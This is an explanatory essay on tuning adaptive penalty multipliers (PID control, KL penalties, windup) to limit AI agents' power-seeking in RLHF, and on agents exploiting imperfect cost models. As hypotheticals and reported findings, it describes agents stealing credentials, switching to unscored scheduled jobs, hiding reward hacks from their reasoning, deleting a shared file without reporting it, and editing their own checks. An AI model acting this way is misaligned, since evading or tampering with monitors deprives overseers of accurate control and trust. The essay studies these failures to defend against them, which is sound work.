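Even if a program can reliably count keys, roles and scheduled jobs, an adaptive multiplier still has to reach the right weight for them and stay near it. In the two-choice example, taking power adds 2 to the reward at a cost of 1. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always takes power when λ is below 2 and never does when λ is above 2, and no value of λ holds the agent at the permitted 2%.

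Suppose training finds the best policy for the current λ before each multiplier update, and the step size is 0.1. A batch in which every episode takes power exceeds the 2% limit by 0.98 and raises λ by 0.098. A batch with no power-taking is 0.02 under the limit and lowers λ by 0.002, so λ needs 49 such batches to come back down. The agent therefore takes power in every episode of one batch out of 50 and in none of the other 49. Power-taking averages 2% over the 50 batches, but no single policy takes power 2% of the time.

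### How the cycle arises

PPO changes the policy in small steps, so in practice the agent swings between the extremes instead of jumping. Let $x$ be the amount by which the mean cost exceeds the limit, and $y$ the amount by which λ exceeds its right value. A simple model of how they move is

$$x' = -\kappa y, \qquad y' = \alpha x$$

where a prime means the change per training step. The cost falls when λ is too high, at a speed that depends on κ. The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit, at a speed that depends on its step size α. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

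$$x'' = -\alpha\kappa\, x$$

This equation also describes a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. If the excess cost starts at $A$ with λ at its right value, the solution is

$$x(t) = A\cos\big(\sqrt{\alpha\kappa}\,t\big), \qquad y(t) = A\sqrt{\alpha/\kappa}\,\sin\big(\sqrt{\alpha\kappa}\,t\big)$$

and a full cycle takes $2\pi/\sqrt{\alpha\kappa}$ steps. With α = 0.04, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, and an illustrative κ of 0.01, that is 314 steps.

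The multiplier runs a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. After about 79 steps the mean cost is back at the limit, but λ is at its highest because it has been adding up excess cost all that time. The cost keeps falling, and at step 157 it is as far below the limit as it was above it at the start. By then λ is back at its right value and still going down, so the cost begins to rise again.

In this model the swings never shrink, and updating in discrete steps can make them grow. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* shows this for a general problem of the same kind, in which training updates both sides simultaneously. With the numbers above, each cycle would be about 6.5% larger than the last. If the multiplier update instead uses the cost of the newly updated policy, the swings stay about the same size.

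Real training usually has some damping. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) starts from a more general equation, published by John Platt and Alan Barr in 1988, in which the damping comes from curvature in the reward and the cost. With enough damping, the cycle dies out. The two-choice example has none because its mean reward and mean cost are both linear in the rate of power-taking.

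### Adding a proportional term

The standard update makes λ a running total of past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues added two terms that are common in industrial controllers. The proportional term depends on the present excess, and the derivative term on how fast the cost is rising. The combination is PID control:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,D\big)$$

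Here $\Delta$ is the latest mean cost minus the limit. $I$ is the running total of $\Delta$, and $I$ cannot go below zero. $D$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives an integral-only rule.

In the spring model, a proportional term adds $K_P x$ to the multiplier. The cost then follows $x' = -\kappa(y + K_P x)$, and the same substitution as before gives

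$$x'' + \kappa K_P\, x' + \alpha\kappa\, x = 0$$

The middle term is friction. The smallest gain that stops the repeated swings, known as critical damping, satisfies $\kappa K_P = 2\sqrt{\alpha\kappa}$, so $K_P = 2\sqrt{\alpha/\kappa}$. In this example that is a gain of 4. If the mean cost starts 1 above the limit and the integral part of λ starts at its right value, the excess develops as follows:

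| Training step | No proportional term | Gain of 1 | Gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.42 | −0.36 | −0.14 |
| 157 | −1 | −0.47 | −0.09 |
| 314 | 1 | 0.21 | −0.01 |

With a gain of 4, the cost dips below the limit once and then returns to it. Even a gain of 1 removes most of the swing within one cycle.

*SPPID* (2026), a paper on controlling multipliers in general optimization problems, gives another explanation of the proportional term. The term has the same effect as adding to the Lagrangian a penalty on the squared violation, which gives the objective the curvature it lacked.

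The drawback of a high gain is that it makes λ more sensitive to noise in the measured cost. At a gain of 4, a batch whose mean cost is 0.5 too high by chance raises λ by 2. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms to reduce this effect.

### From simulated robots to current practice

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues tested these controllers on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur cost for touching hazards. In most tasks, the cost under the plain multiplier oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly. On one task with a four-legged robot, a larger step size for λ made the swings shorter and smaller, as the spring model predicts. But the largest step sizes made λ swing between extremes, and the robot earned less reward. A proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of step sizes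 and kept the reward high. On another task, the derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

The right multiplier also depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, λ has to be ten times larger too, and a controller with unchanged settings takes longer to reach that value. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Training then went almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. The correction could be useful in RLHF, where developers may retrain the reward model between rounds and unintentionally change its scale.

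PID remains in use for safe reinforcement learning. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the PID update rule in one version of its method. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents PPO-Lagrangian and PID as current methods, along with newer controllers based on active disturbance rejection, which estimate outside influences on the cost and compensate for them. *CSPO* points out that PID gives developers more settings to tune.

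Tuning may be harder with several limits. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID on a task with more than one constraint, using settings similar to the original paper's. Only a narrow range of integral gains, around 0.001, kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits. The method also included a step that reduces conflicts between the constraints' gradients, so the remaining instability probably came from the multipliers. Settings that work for a single limit may therefore not work when developers set separate limits on harm and power.

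Language-model researchers have mostly used simpler rules. Girgis and colleagues use the plain update and don't let λ fall below zero. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji and colleagues also cap it. A cap keeps λ from growing without limit, but it doesn't damp its oscillations.

### How the KL penalty smooths the jump

Language models have some protection against oscillation that the robots lacked, because RLHF normally includes a KL penalty. With this penalty, the best policy's odds of taking power in the two-choice example are the reference policy's odds times $e^{(2-\lambda)/\beta}$. These odds change continuously with λ, so each rate of taking power between 0 and 1 has its own value of λ.

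If the reference policy takes power in 2% of episodes, the best policy's rates are:

| λ | No KL penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 75% | 3.3% |
| 1.9 | 100% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| 2.0 | any rate | 2% | 2% |
| 2.1 | 0% | 0.75% | 1.8% |
| 2.3 | 0% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0.014% | 1.2% |

With β = 0.1, λ must be about 2.3 to meet a limit of 0.1%. With β = 1, it must be about 5, because the stronger KL penalty keeps the agent closer to its original behavior. Under Safe RLHF's scaling, which keeps the KL weight fixed as λ rises, λ would have to be about 2.5 to meet the same limit.

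The formula also shows that at β = 0.1, small errors in λ can produce large relative changes in rare behavior, even when λ looks steady on a graph. An error of 0.1 in λ changes the odds of taking power by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, and an error of 0.3 changes them by a factor of 20. If λ swings between 2.0 and 2.6 around a right value of 2.3, and the policy keeps up with it, the rate of power-taking swings between 2% and 0.005%.

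If training found the best policy for each λ before updating λ again, the multiplier would settle for any reasonably small step size. With $p$ as the permitted rate of power-taking, a small error in λ would shrink at every update by a fraction

$$\frac{\alpha\, p(1-p)}{\beta}$$

At a limit of 2%, with α = 0.04 and β = 0.1, half the error in λ is gone after about 88 updates. At a limit of 0.1%, this takes about 1,700 updates, because an error in λ changes the mean cost by much less. A step size 20 times larger would restore the earlier speed, and in this example, sampling noise from batches of 512 would then move λ by only about 0.01. The step size for a power multiplier should therefore depend on how strict the limit is, and the step size used for a harm cost may be far too small.

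### Slow recovery after a quiet period

Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule can also lower λ, and so the penalty for stealing credentials, right after a batch in which the agent stole one. Suppose 511 episodes in a batch have a cost of −4 and one, in which the agent steals a credential, has a cost of +10. The theft raises the batch mean by only 0.027, to about −3.97. If the limit is −3, λ is 1 and the step size is 0.04, λ falls by 3.8%, compared with 3.9% if the theft had not happened. Safe RLHF uses a moving average of the cost instead of the latest batch's mean, which would weaken the episode's effect on λ further.

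If the mean cost stays 1 below the limit, λ takes about 2,475 steps to fall from 1 to 0.01. If the cost then rises to 2 above the limit and stays there, λ takes about 1,240 steps to return to 1. The first doubling, from 0.01 to 0.02, takes about 625 of those steps.

These times follow from an approximation that holds when each step changes λ only slightly:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_k} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda_0} + \alpha\sum_{j<k}\big(b-\hat{C}_j\big)$$

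The sum adds up how far the cost has been below the limit, so the agent can exceed the limit later by the amount it has accumulated. In the example, the agent stays 1 unit below the limit per step for 2,475 steps, then exceeds it by 2 units per step for half as long. Its mean cost over the whole period is exactly at the limit. Averaging lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones within a batch, and this rule also lets months of low cost during training offset weeks of high cost.

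On the same cost scale, if the mean cost is 2 above the limit, the agent takes power in about 21% of episodes. With 512 episodes per batch, it would do so in roughly 136,000 episodes before λ returned to 1. At first the cost has only 1% of the weight in the policy update, so the excess would probably grow and make λ rise faster. If the agent began taking power in every episode, λ would return to 1 in about 190 steps, but by then the developers would have a much worse habit to train away.

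Control engineers call a similar problem windup, in which a controller accumulates so much past error that it responds late when conditions change. *SPPID* includes a controller designed to prevent this for upper limits. In the PID rule of Stooke and colleagues, the running total cannot fall below zero, so a long safe period cannot build up credit against later violations. The multiplier in the standard rule cannot fall below zero either. With the same step size and excess, it rises from 0.01 to 1 in 13 steps. A proportional gain of 4 would be faster, adding 8 to λ at the first batch that exceeds the limit by 2.

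Developers could also avoid most of the problem by changing the cost. If they clip each episode's score at zero and set a limit of 0.001, a spotless batch is only 0.001 below the limit. With a step size of 0.04, the standard rule lowers λ by 0.00004 after each spotless batch, so it takes 2,500 of them to lower λ by 0.1. The penalty therefore stays in place through long runs of spotless batches, as it should for a limit on rare acts. But neither a faster controller nor a clipped cost helps when power-taking is too rare to show up in the batches.

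### The average policy and the released one

The usual guarantee for a moving multiplier concerns the average over training. Because the standard rule never leaves λ lower than its old value plus $\eta(C_k - b)$, adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(C_k - b\big) \le \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta\, T}$$

where $C_k$ is the measured mean cost of the policy at step $k$. If λ never goes above 10 and the step size is 0.04, the average excess over 10,000 steps is at most 0.025. This holds even for the agent that takes power in every episode of one batch out of 50. The inequality does not limit the cost of the last policy, which is normally the one that developers release.

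*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* proves a result of this kind for language models. Its method builds on DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The method trains a new policy for each value of λ, estimates that policy's cost, and updates λ. After $K$ rounds, it picks one of the $K$ policies at random. With high probability, the shortfall in reward and the excess in cost are each at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{K}$, plus an error from limited data. Halving the $1/\sqrt{K}$ term takes four times as many rounds.

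The theorem assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that at least one policy has a mean cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), and that the developers know an upper bound related to the right multiplier. For the data error to be small, the preference data must also cover the kinds of answers that the policies give. This last condition is the most doubtful for power, because an agent may find a way to take access that doesn't appear in the data. The proof also treats the score of every possible answer as a separate unknown. Extending it to policies that a neural network can represent is future work.

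If developers randomly chose one policy from the training run of the agent that takes power in one batch out of 50, they would have a 2% chance of releasing a policy that always takes power. The risk is the same when a whole fleet of agents shares one random draw. To get the average behavior in use, developers would have to store all the policies and randomly choose one for each episode. A thousand versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take up about 14 terabytes.

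*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* aims to make the last policy itself converge. At each step, training first makes a provisional update of the policy and λ, using the previous values. It then returns to the starting point and makes the real update, using the provisional values as a forecast. This counteracts the delay that causes the cycle. In the spring model with the same step sizes, this kind of update turns the 6.5% growth per cycle into a reduction of about 6%. The damping is far weaker than with a proportional gain of 4, though larger step sizes would strengthen it.

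The paper proves that, with exact updates, the last policy converges to the best one within the cost limit. For neural networks, it proves only that the last policy gets close, within a distance that depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a reference policy that gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. A language model gives every answer a positive probability, but with 32,000 possible tokens and answers of 512 tokens, the minimum must be below 1 in $10^{2300}$.

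### Multipliers in language-model training

Dai and colleagues graph λ and the smoothed cost for the first round of Safe RLHF to show that λ shrinks once the model meets the limit, which keeps training from pushing harmlessness further than necessary. In *Safe RLHF-V*, λ also ended at zero, after oscillating near the limit. These graphs show that a multiplier can rise and fall as intended, but they are a weak test of whether it can stay positive for long. A power multiplier might have to, because as long as extra access keeps earning reward, the agent will return to taking it when λ gets too low.

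In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, λ rose and fell over only 20 steps with batches of 16, starting from a model trained with λ fixed at 2. That is too few steps to show whether λ would have settled. They improved the model considerably, but the fixed-λ versions had already done better than most of the competing methods.

The same paper reports training the adaptive version with several thresholds, and the results suggest that the endpoint was sensitive to small changes in the threshold. Loosening it from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the average cost on test prompts by about 1.5 and the average reward by about 5.7. A change that small should barely matter if λ has settled. Ordinary variation between runs might explain some of the difference, and the cost model used for testing was not the one that controlled λ.

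The best evidence that a multiplier can settle in a language model comes from a limit on length. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems while keeping its average response within a token budget. In each run, with budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and all other settings unchanged, the average length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed close to it. Step sizes of 0.002 and 0.01 gave similar results once training had stabilized, although the run with the larger step also had a lower cap on λ.

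Liu and colleagues' first design penalized each answer in proportion to its length minus the budget, so answers below the budget got a bonus for being even shorter. Early in training, the model collapsed into extremely short, useless answers. They fixed this by penalizing only the tokens above the budget, while still updating λ from the plain average length. The same change would suit a power cost, since an agent that already takes no unnecessary access shouldn't get a bonus for avoiding access it needs.

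Length is much easier to control than power because every answer has a length, a program can count it exactly, and a single batch gives a good estimate of the mean. Even so, the model trained with a budget of 1,000 tokens averaged 1,643 on the test benchmarks, where the researchers allowed much longer answers than in training.

### When oscillation matters

For robots that wear out or damage their surroundings, every violation during training is a loss. An agent that takes spare credentials in a sealed practice environment harms nobody, so developers can tolerate some oscillation there if the policy they eventually release is good. This argument depends on the environment really being sealed, and developers shouldn't rely on that too heavily, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a security evaluation.

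Developers could average λ over a few full cycles, freeze it at that average, and continue training until the policy stops changing, rather than release whatever policy training happens to end with. In the spring model, the errors in λ cancel over a full cycle, so the average is the correct value. A KL penalty would also give the agent a single best policy at the frozen λ, instead of leaving it indifferent between always and never taking power. Developers would still have to test the finished policy on fresh tasks.

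When the right value is uncertain, it makes sense to freeze λ on the high side. In the two-choice example with β = 0.1 and a reference rate of 2%, raising λ from 2.0 to 2.3 reduces the agent's reward very little. Lowering it by the same amount, to 1.7, would let the agent take power in about 29% of episodes.

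## Whether the policy learns to exploit the cost model

A multiplier that settles at exactly the right value still limits only what the cost model measures. Let $C^*$ be the excess power that an agent really takes in an episode, and let $U$ be the amount by which the cost model underestimates it. Then

$$C^* = C + U, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C^*] \le b + \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$$

whenever the constraint holds. On the transcripts that annotators labeled, $U$ may average about zero, because false alarms cancel missed cases. But the constraint averages over the episodes that the trained policy produces, and training favors episodes with a high reward and a low score.

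### Why training selects underestimates

With a KL penalty, the best policy for a given λ is

$$\pi \ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(R-\lambda C)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(R-\lambda C^*+\lambda U)/\beta}$$

Each unit by which the cost model underestimates an episode's cost counts as λ units of extra reward. Suppose two episodes have the same reward and the same true cost, but the cost model underestimates the cost of one by 1. With λ = 2 and β = 0.1, training raises that episode's probability $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as much as the other's.

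Most errors are smaller and less systematic. When λ rises slightly, the mean underestimate changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]}{d\lambda} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)-\mathrm{Cov}(U,C^*)}{\beta}$$

If the true cost has a variance of 4 and the errors are unrelated to it with a variance of 1, the measured cost falls at a rate of 5/β and the true cost at 4/β. A fifth of the apparent improvement is then error. Developers could compensate by choosing a slightly lower limit. The problem is much worse if the cost model misses an entire method of taking power, because then the true cost may not fall at all.

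### Two ways to take the same access

In the two-choice example, honest work earns a reward of 1 and taking power earns 3. Suppose the agent can take power either by stealing an administrator's login or by scheduling a job that runs under the administrator's account. Both give it the same access and reward, and both have a true cost of 1. But the cost model's training data included only stolen logins, so the model scores the theft 1 and the scheduled job 0.

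| Net reward | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stolen login | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Scheduled job | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that has only discovered theft keeps stealing while the multiplier λ is below 2. Above 2, honest work earns a higher penalized reward than theft, but the scheduled job earns more than either. If the agent finds the scheduled job, the measured cost drops to zero and λ falls. Under the standard rule, with a step size of 0.04 and a limit of 0.02, λ takes about 3,100 batches to fall from 2.5 to zero. If the cost model instead scores clean-looking episodes at −4 and the limit is −3, the fall takes 63 batches. By the end, the agent takes power in every episode even though the constraint is satisfied and λ is zero.

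A KL penalty can prevent this if the reference policy rarely uses the unscored method. Suppose the reference policy steals a login in 2% of episodes and schedules a job in one episode out of a million. The best policies that meet the 2% limit are:

| β | λ | Measured cost | Episodes with a scheduled job | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.02 | 97.8% | 0.998 |
| 0.15 | 1.93 | 0.02 | 37.9% | 0.40 |
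| 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 2.2% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.0007% | 0.02 |

The measured cost is the same in every row. A stronger penalty keeps the true cost low, but it also limits what the agent can learn about doing its job. In practice, PPO might take a long time to reach the policy in the top row, because it would rarely sample an action with a probability of one in a million. Once it did, each success would make the action more likely.

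In the top row, λ is still well above zero, so a graph of it would show no sign of a problem. Suppose developers begin another round with this policy as the new reference, as Safe RLHF does. The new reference already steals in only 2% of episodes and uses the scheduled job in nearly all the others. With the same cost model, a λ of practically zero is then enough to keep theft at 2%.

The reward is a better clue. In this example, it should have fallen from 3 to 1.04 when the constraint took effect. If the measured cost disappears and the reward stays near 3, either the agent has found an honest method that works just as well or the cost model is failing to detect some power acquisition. Developers should read those transcripts to find out which.

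A low cost can also be misleading when the reward is low. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, lower cost on a simulated racetrack largely reflected less distance traveled, and no policy completed a single stage of the route. In heavy simulated traffic, the paper's method reduced the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of its episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% under plain PPO-Lagrangian. Similarly, an agent that avoided every task involving a server would have an excellent power score, even though it left those tasks undone.

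The scheduled job has a cost score of zero, so neither a tail limit nor a fixed penalty would solve the problem. The job never appears among the worst episodes, which are the ones a tail limit constrains, and its penalty stays at zero however large the weight.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Dai and colleagues tested each round's cost model on labeled data that they had not used to train it:

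| Cost model | Ranked the pair correctly | Classified safe/unsafe correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Trained on data from all rounds | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The ranking figures look poor, but part of the problem is the labels. Annotators agreed with each other on 66.53% of safety judgments. If each annotator independently matches the true ranking with probability $a$, then

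$$a^2+(1-a)^2 = 0.6653, \qquad a \approx 0.79$$

Even a perfect cost model would then match an annotator's ranking only about 79% of the time, so these models were fairly close to the best possible result.

The safe/unsafe figures matter more for a limit because they test whether the cost model's zero point separates safe answers from unsafe ones. The error rate rose from about 4% in round 1 to about 15% in round 2. Each round had its own test data, so the cost model may not have become worse. By round 2, the policy had stopped giving many of the blatantly harmful answers and the researchers had added prompts from their own attacks, so the remaining answers were probably harder to classify. Training against the cost model would also raise the error rate, because it removes mainly the unsafe answers that the model classifies correctly.

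A cost model's accuracy before training gives developers little evidence about whether the policy will learn to exploit it. Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers on some text games and tested them on others. Average recall, the share of real cases that a classifier catches, was 89.6% over all the attributes and between 85.0% and 89.2% for the four kinds of power. Suppose a power cost model has a recall of 87% before training, so it catches 87 cases out of 100. Power-taking falls by 87% if training eliminates those 87 cases and the agent does nothing else instead, but it doesn't fall at all if the agent replaces them with 87 more cases like the 13 that the model misses.

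The text games provide some evidence that the policy doesn't learn to exploit the cost model. The agent with an artificial conscience scored low on power according to the benchmark's own annotations, not the classifier that supplied its penalty, so the penalty reduced power and not just the classifier's estimate of it. However, these agents could not invent a method that the games' writers hadn't thought of.

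Agents could still switch from one kind of bad behavior to another. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents with their newer classifiers, power-seeking and violence were negatively correlated with deception and spying. The researchers suggest that the games often let agents lie as a milder alternative to attacking. A power cost might likewise push an agent toward deception, which would make its transcripts harder to score.

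Judges other than the cost model also found that Safe RLHF made the model less harmful. The final model gained about 268 Elo points for harmlessness in GPT-4's ratings, close to the 238 in human ratings. Peng and colleagues later found less agreement when they tested an Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF. The cost model rated about nine in ten answers safe, while GPT-4 rated only about half safe. GPT-4 may be stricter, or it may have judged answers to harder prompts. To detect exploitation, developers would have to measure the gap between the two ratings before training as well and see whether it grows.

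### When a better score stops meaning better behavior

Moskovitz and colleagues measured where this kind of gap opens for rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the model's reply matched the words of a real reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent. They trained on one score at a time, without a KL penalty, and evaluated the replies with a separate metric that averaged measures of text quality and variety. As either training score rose, the evaluation improved at first and then got worse. They call the turning point a proxy point. When the two scores were combined, the evaluation was highest at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points.

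Their constraints use the proxy points as thresholds. One version keeps the model as close as possible to its original behavior while requiring each score to reach its threshold. Another requires each score to stay at its threshold, so the multiplier can push the score down as well as up. Finding the thresholds requires some access to the true objective. The researchers either fit a surface to the results of several full training runs or check the evaluation periodically during a single run and search for better thresholds. Their "true" objective was itself a set of automatic measures, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the experiment mainly illustrates the principle.

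A limit on power already applies part of this principle. Once the mean cost is under $b$, λ falls and training stops pushing the score down, whereas an agent trained to minimize the score would keep looking for errors in it. A very strict limit loses this advantage. Suppose the cost model gives careful human administrators an average of 0.01 on the same tasks because of false alarms. An agent can only reach 0.001 by avoiding ordinary work or by finding ways to score lower than an honest administrator would. It would be sensible to score some human work first and set the limit no lower than its average. For irreversible acts, where developers want a limit far below 0.01, they would need a more accurate cost model first.

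### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a cost model that reads whole transcripts would read the reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run that was not part of any production model. Terms related to hacking (shortcuts that cheat the grading) became 61% rarer, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model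 mention its hacks less often.

If the solution features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Counting suspicious words would have suggested a large improvement despite the overall increase.

Other models might react less strongly, since Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. But the problem also occurs outside Google. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied OpenAI's o3-mini on programming tasks. They found that models under enough pressure learn to hide their intent in their reasoning, as thezvi summarizes it in *The Most Forbidden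 Technique*.

An agent could lower a power score in the same way. It might still keep a key in case it needs the key later, but stop writing that it plans to. The danger is greatest if the cost model relies on alarming words, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* suggests some do. The multiplier λ would make this worse because it would fall as the admissions disappeared, shrinking the penalty on the remaining cases.

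Google's result doesn't apply to a program that compares the list of keys before and after a job, because the program's output is the same whatever the agent writes. The result also doesn't show that every penalty on behavior makes a model secretive, since mentions held steady in the run without visible reasoning.

### Scoring the machine instead of the transcript

Developers should therefore score the agent's commands and their effects, and remove its reasoning and closing summary from the cost model's input. A program that lists scheduled jobs as well as logins would give both methods in the example a cost of 1, so the agent would gain nothing by switching between them.

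The agent could still gain by using places that the program doesn't check. It might put a key in a backup that somebody will restore next month, or persuade another agent to keep one for it. These gaps are easier to close than gaps in a learned score, because a programmer can add backups to the list of places to check and the check will keep working. There is no such list for influence over people, so developers would still depend on a model that reads messages, and the agent could still learn which phrasing scores well.

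The program also has to run where the agent can't alter it. An agent with root access could edit the list of keys the program reads, or replace the program itself. Checking a copy of the disk from a separate machine would be safer than running the check on the server.

### Retraining on what the agent has learned

Safe RLHF retrained its cost model in every round. The researchers also trained a combined model on data from all three rounds, but used it only for evaluation. They could not have trained the policy with it from the start, because they needed the intermediate policies to find new weaknesses and collect the data.

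In the two-choice example, annotators would mark the scheduled jobs as unsafe, and the next cost model would give them a score of 1. Removing the behavior from the policy is harder than correcting the cost model. If the exploiting policy from the β = 0.1 case becomes the new reference, it takes power in 99.8% of episodes, and λ has to reach about 3.0 to bring the rate down to 2%. If developers return to the original reference policy, a λ of 2.0 is enough. Developers should therefore use the exploiting policy as a source of examples and start the next round from the original reference policy.

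To find exploitation, annotators need to review episodes that the cost model scored as acceptable, especially those with unusually high rewards, whereas red-teamers usually look for prompts that make a model do something visibly bad. If 1% of the episodes scored as acceptable contain an exploit, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The annotators still have to recognize it, which is difficult when they disagree about what counts as excess power.

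Retraining the cost model only covers methods the agent has already used, and training will push the next policy toward whatever the new cost model misses. If there are only a few such methods, several rounds may exhaust them. Three rounds on a small chat model are too few to tell, and an agent that can write any command probably has many more methods available.

### Using several cost models

Developers could train five cost models and use the highest of their scores. Suppose each model misses 12.5% of the ways to take power, about the average for Mujtaba and colleagues' power classifiers. If the misses are independent, only 0.003% of these methods get past all five models. But models that learn from the same labels make many of the same mistakes. If half of each model's misses are common to all five, about 6% of the methods get past the group, and training would select those methods. Adding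 more models with the same misses wouldn't help.

Taking the highest score also raises the number of false alarms. The power classifiers for text games wrongly flagged about 11% of innocent actions. Five such classifiers with independent errors would together flag about 45%, which would make ordinary work almost impossible under a strict limit.

Disagreement between the models may be more useful as a warning than as a cost. The networks in *BCPPO* disagreed more where their training data was sparse, so developers could send episodes with high disagreement to annotators. That evidence comes from robots with a known cost function, and the networks only had to predict how much cost would follow. It doesn't show whether several models of human judgment would disagree about a scheduled job that none had seen in training, or would all assign it zero cost.

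To make the errors more independent, developers could combine checks that use different kinds of evidence, such as a model that reads commands, a program that inspects the machine and another that reads network traffic. An agent would then need a method that evades all three.

### A judge that stays out of training

Baker and colleagues found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal cheating far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. Even GPT-4o, a weaker model, could effectively monitor o3-mini this way. An agent's reasoning may be the best evidence of why it kept a key, but including that reasoning in the power cost gives the agent a reason to stop writing it down. *The Most Forbidden Technique* argues that developers should train only on the outcome and never on the method they use to detect misbehavior.

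To limit power acquisition, developers could include the keys and roles in the cost and reserve the reasoning and network logs for testing. A separate judge helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the cost model. Safe RLHF's combined cost model is a weak judge because it learned from the same annotations as the models used in training. Human reviewers or a different language model, like the one Chittepu and colleagues used on HarmBench, are better judges.

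An outside tester, such as the security company Gray Swan, is more independent still. Gray Swan measures how often models cheat in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, running each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. A judge that read only a closing summary could easily miss this. These tests measure cheating in general, so testing a power limit would require its own scenarios, which developers should not see beforehand.

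Even a good judge can become a less reliable check if developers use it repeatedly. Suppose every training run produces an agent that exploits the cost model, and the judge detects the exploitation in nine runs out of ten. Developers who discard each agent that fails and keep retraining will eventually release one that passes, even though they never trained on the judge's scores. They need to respond to a failure by changing the cost model or the tasks, and then test the next agent on new scenarios.

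Developers could also let the judge correct the multiplier by adding its estimate of the missed cost to the measured cost before each update of λ. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* tried something similar, adding a learned score to the multiplier's update but leaving the cost unchanged, and the score had a negligible effect on λ. A larger effect would not have helped in the example with the scheduled job, because λ multiplies a cost score of zero there. λ would keep rising without changing the policy's behavior, and the higher penalty would fall only on stolen logins and on honest work that the cost model flags by mistake. The correction has to change the episodes' scores, and a judge that supplies those scores is no longer outside training.
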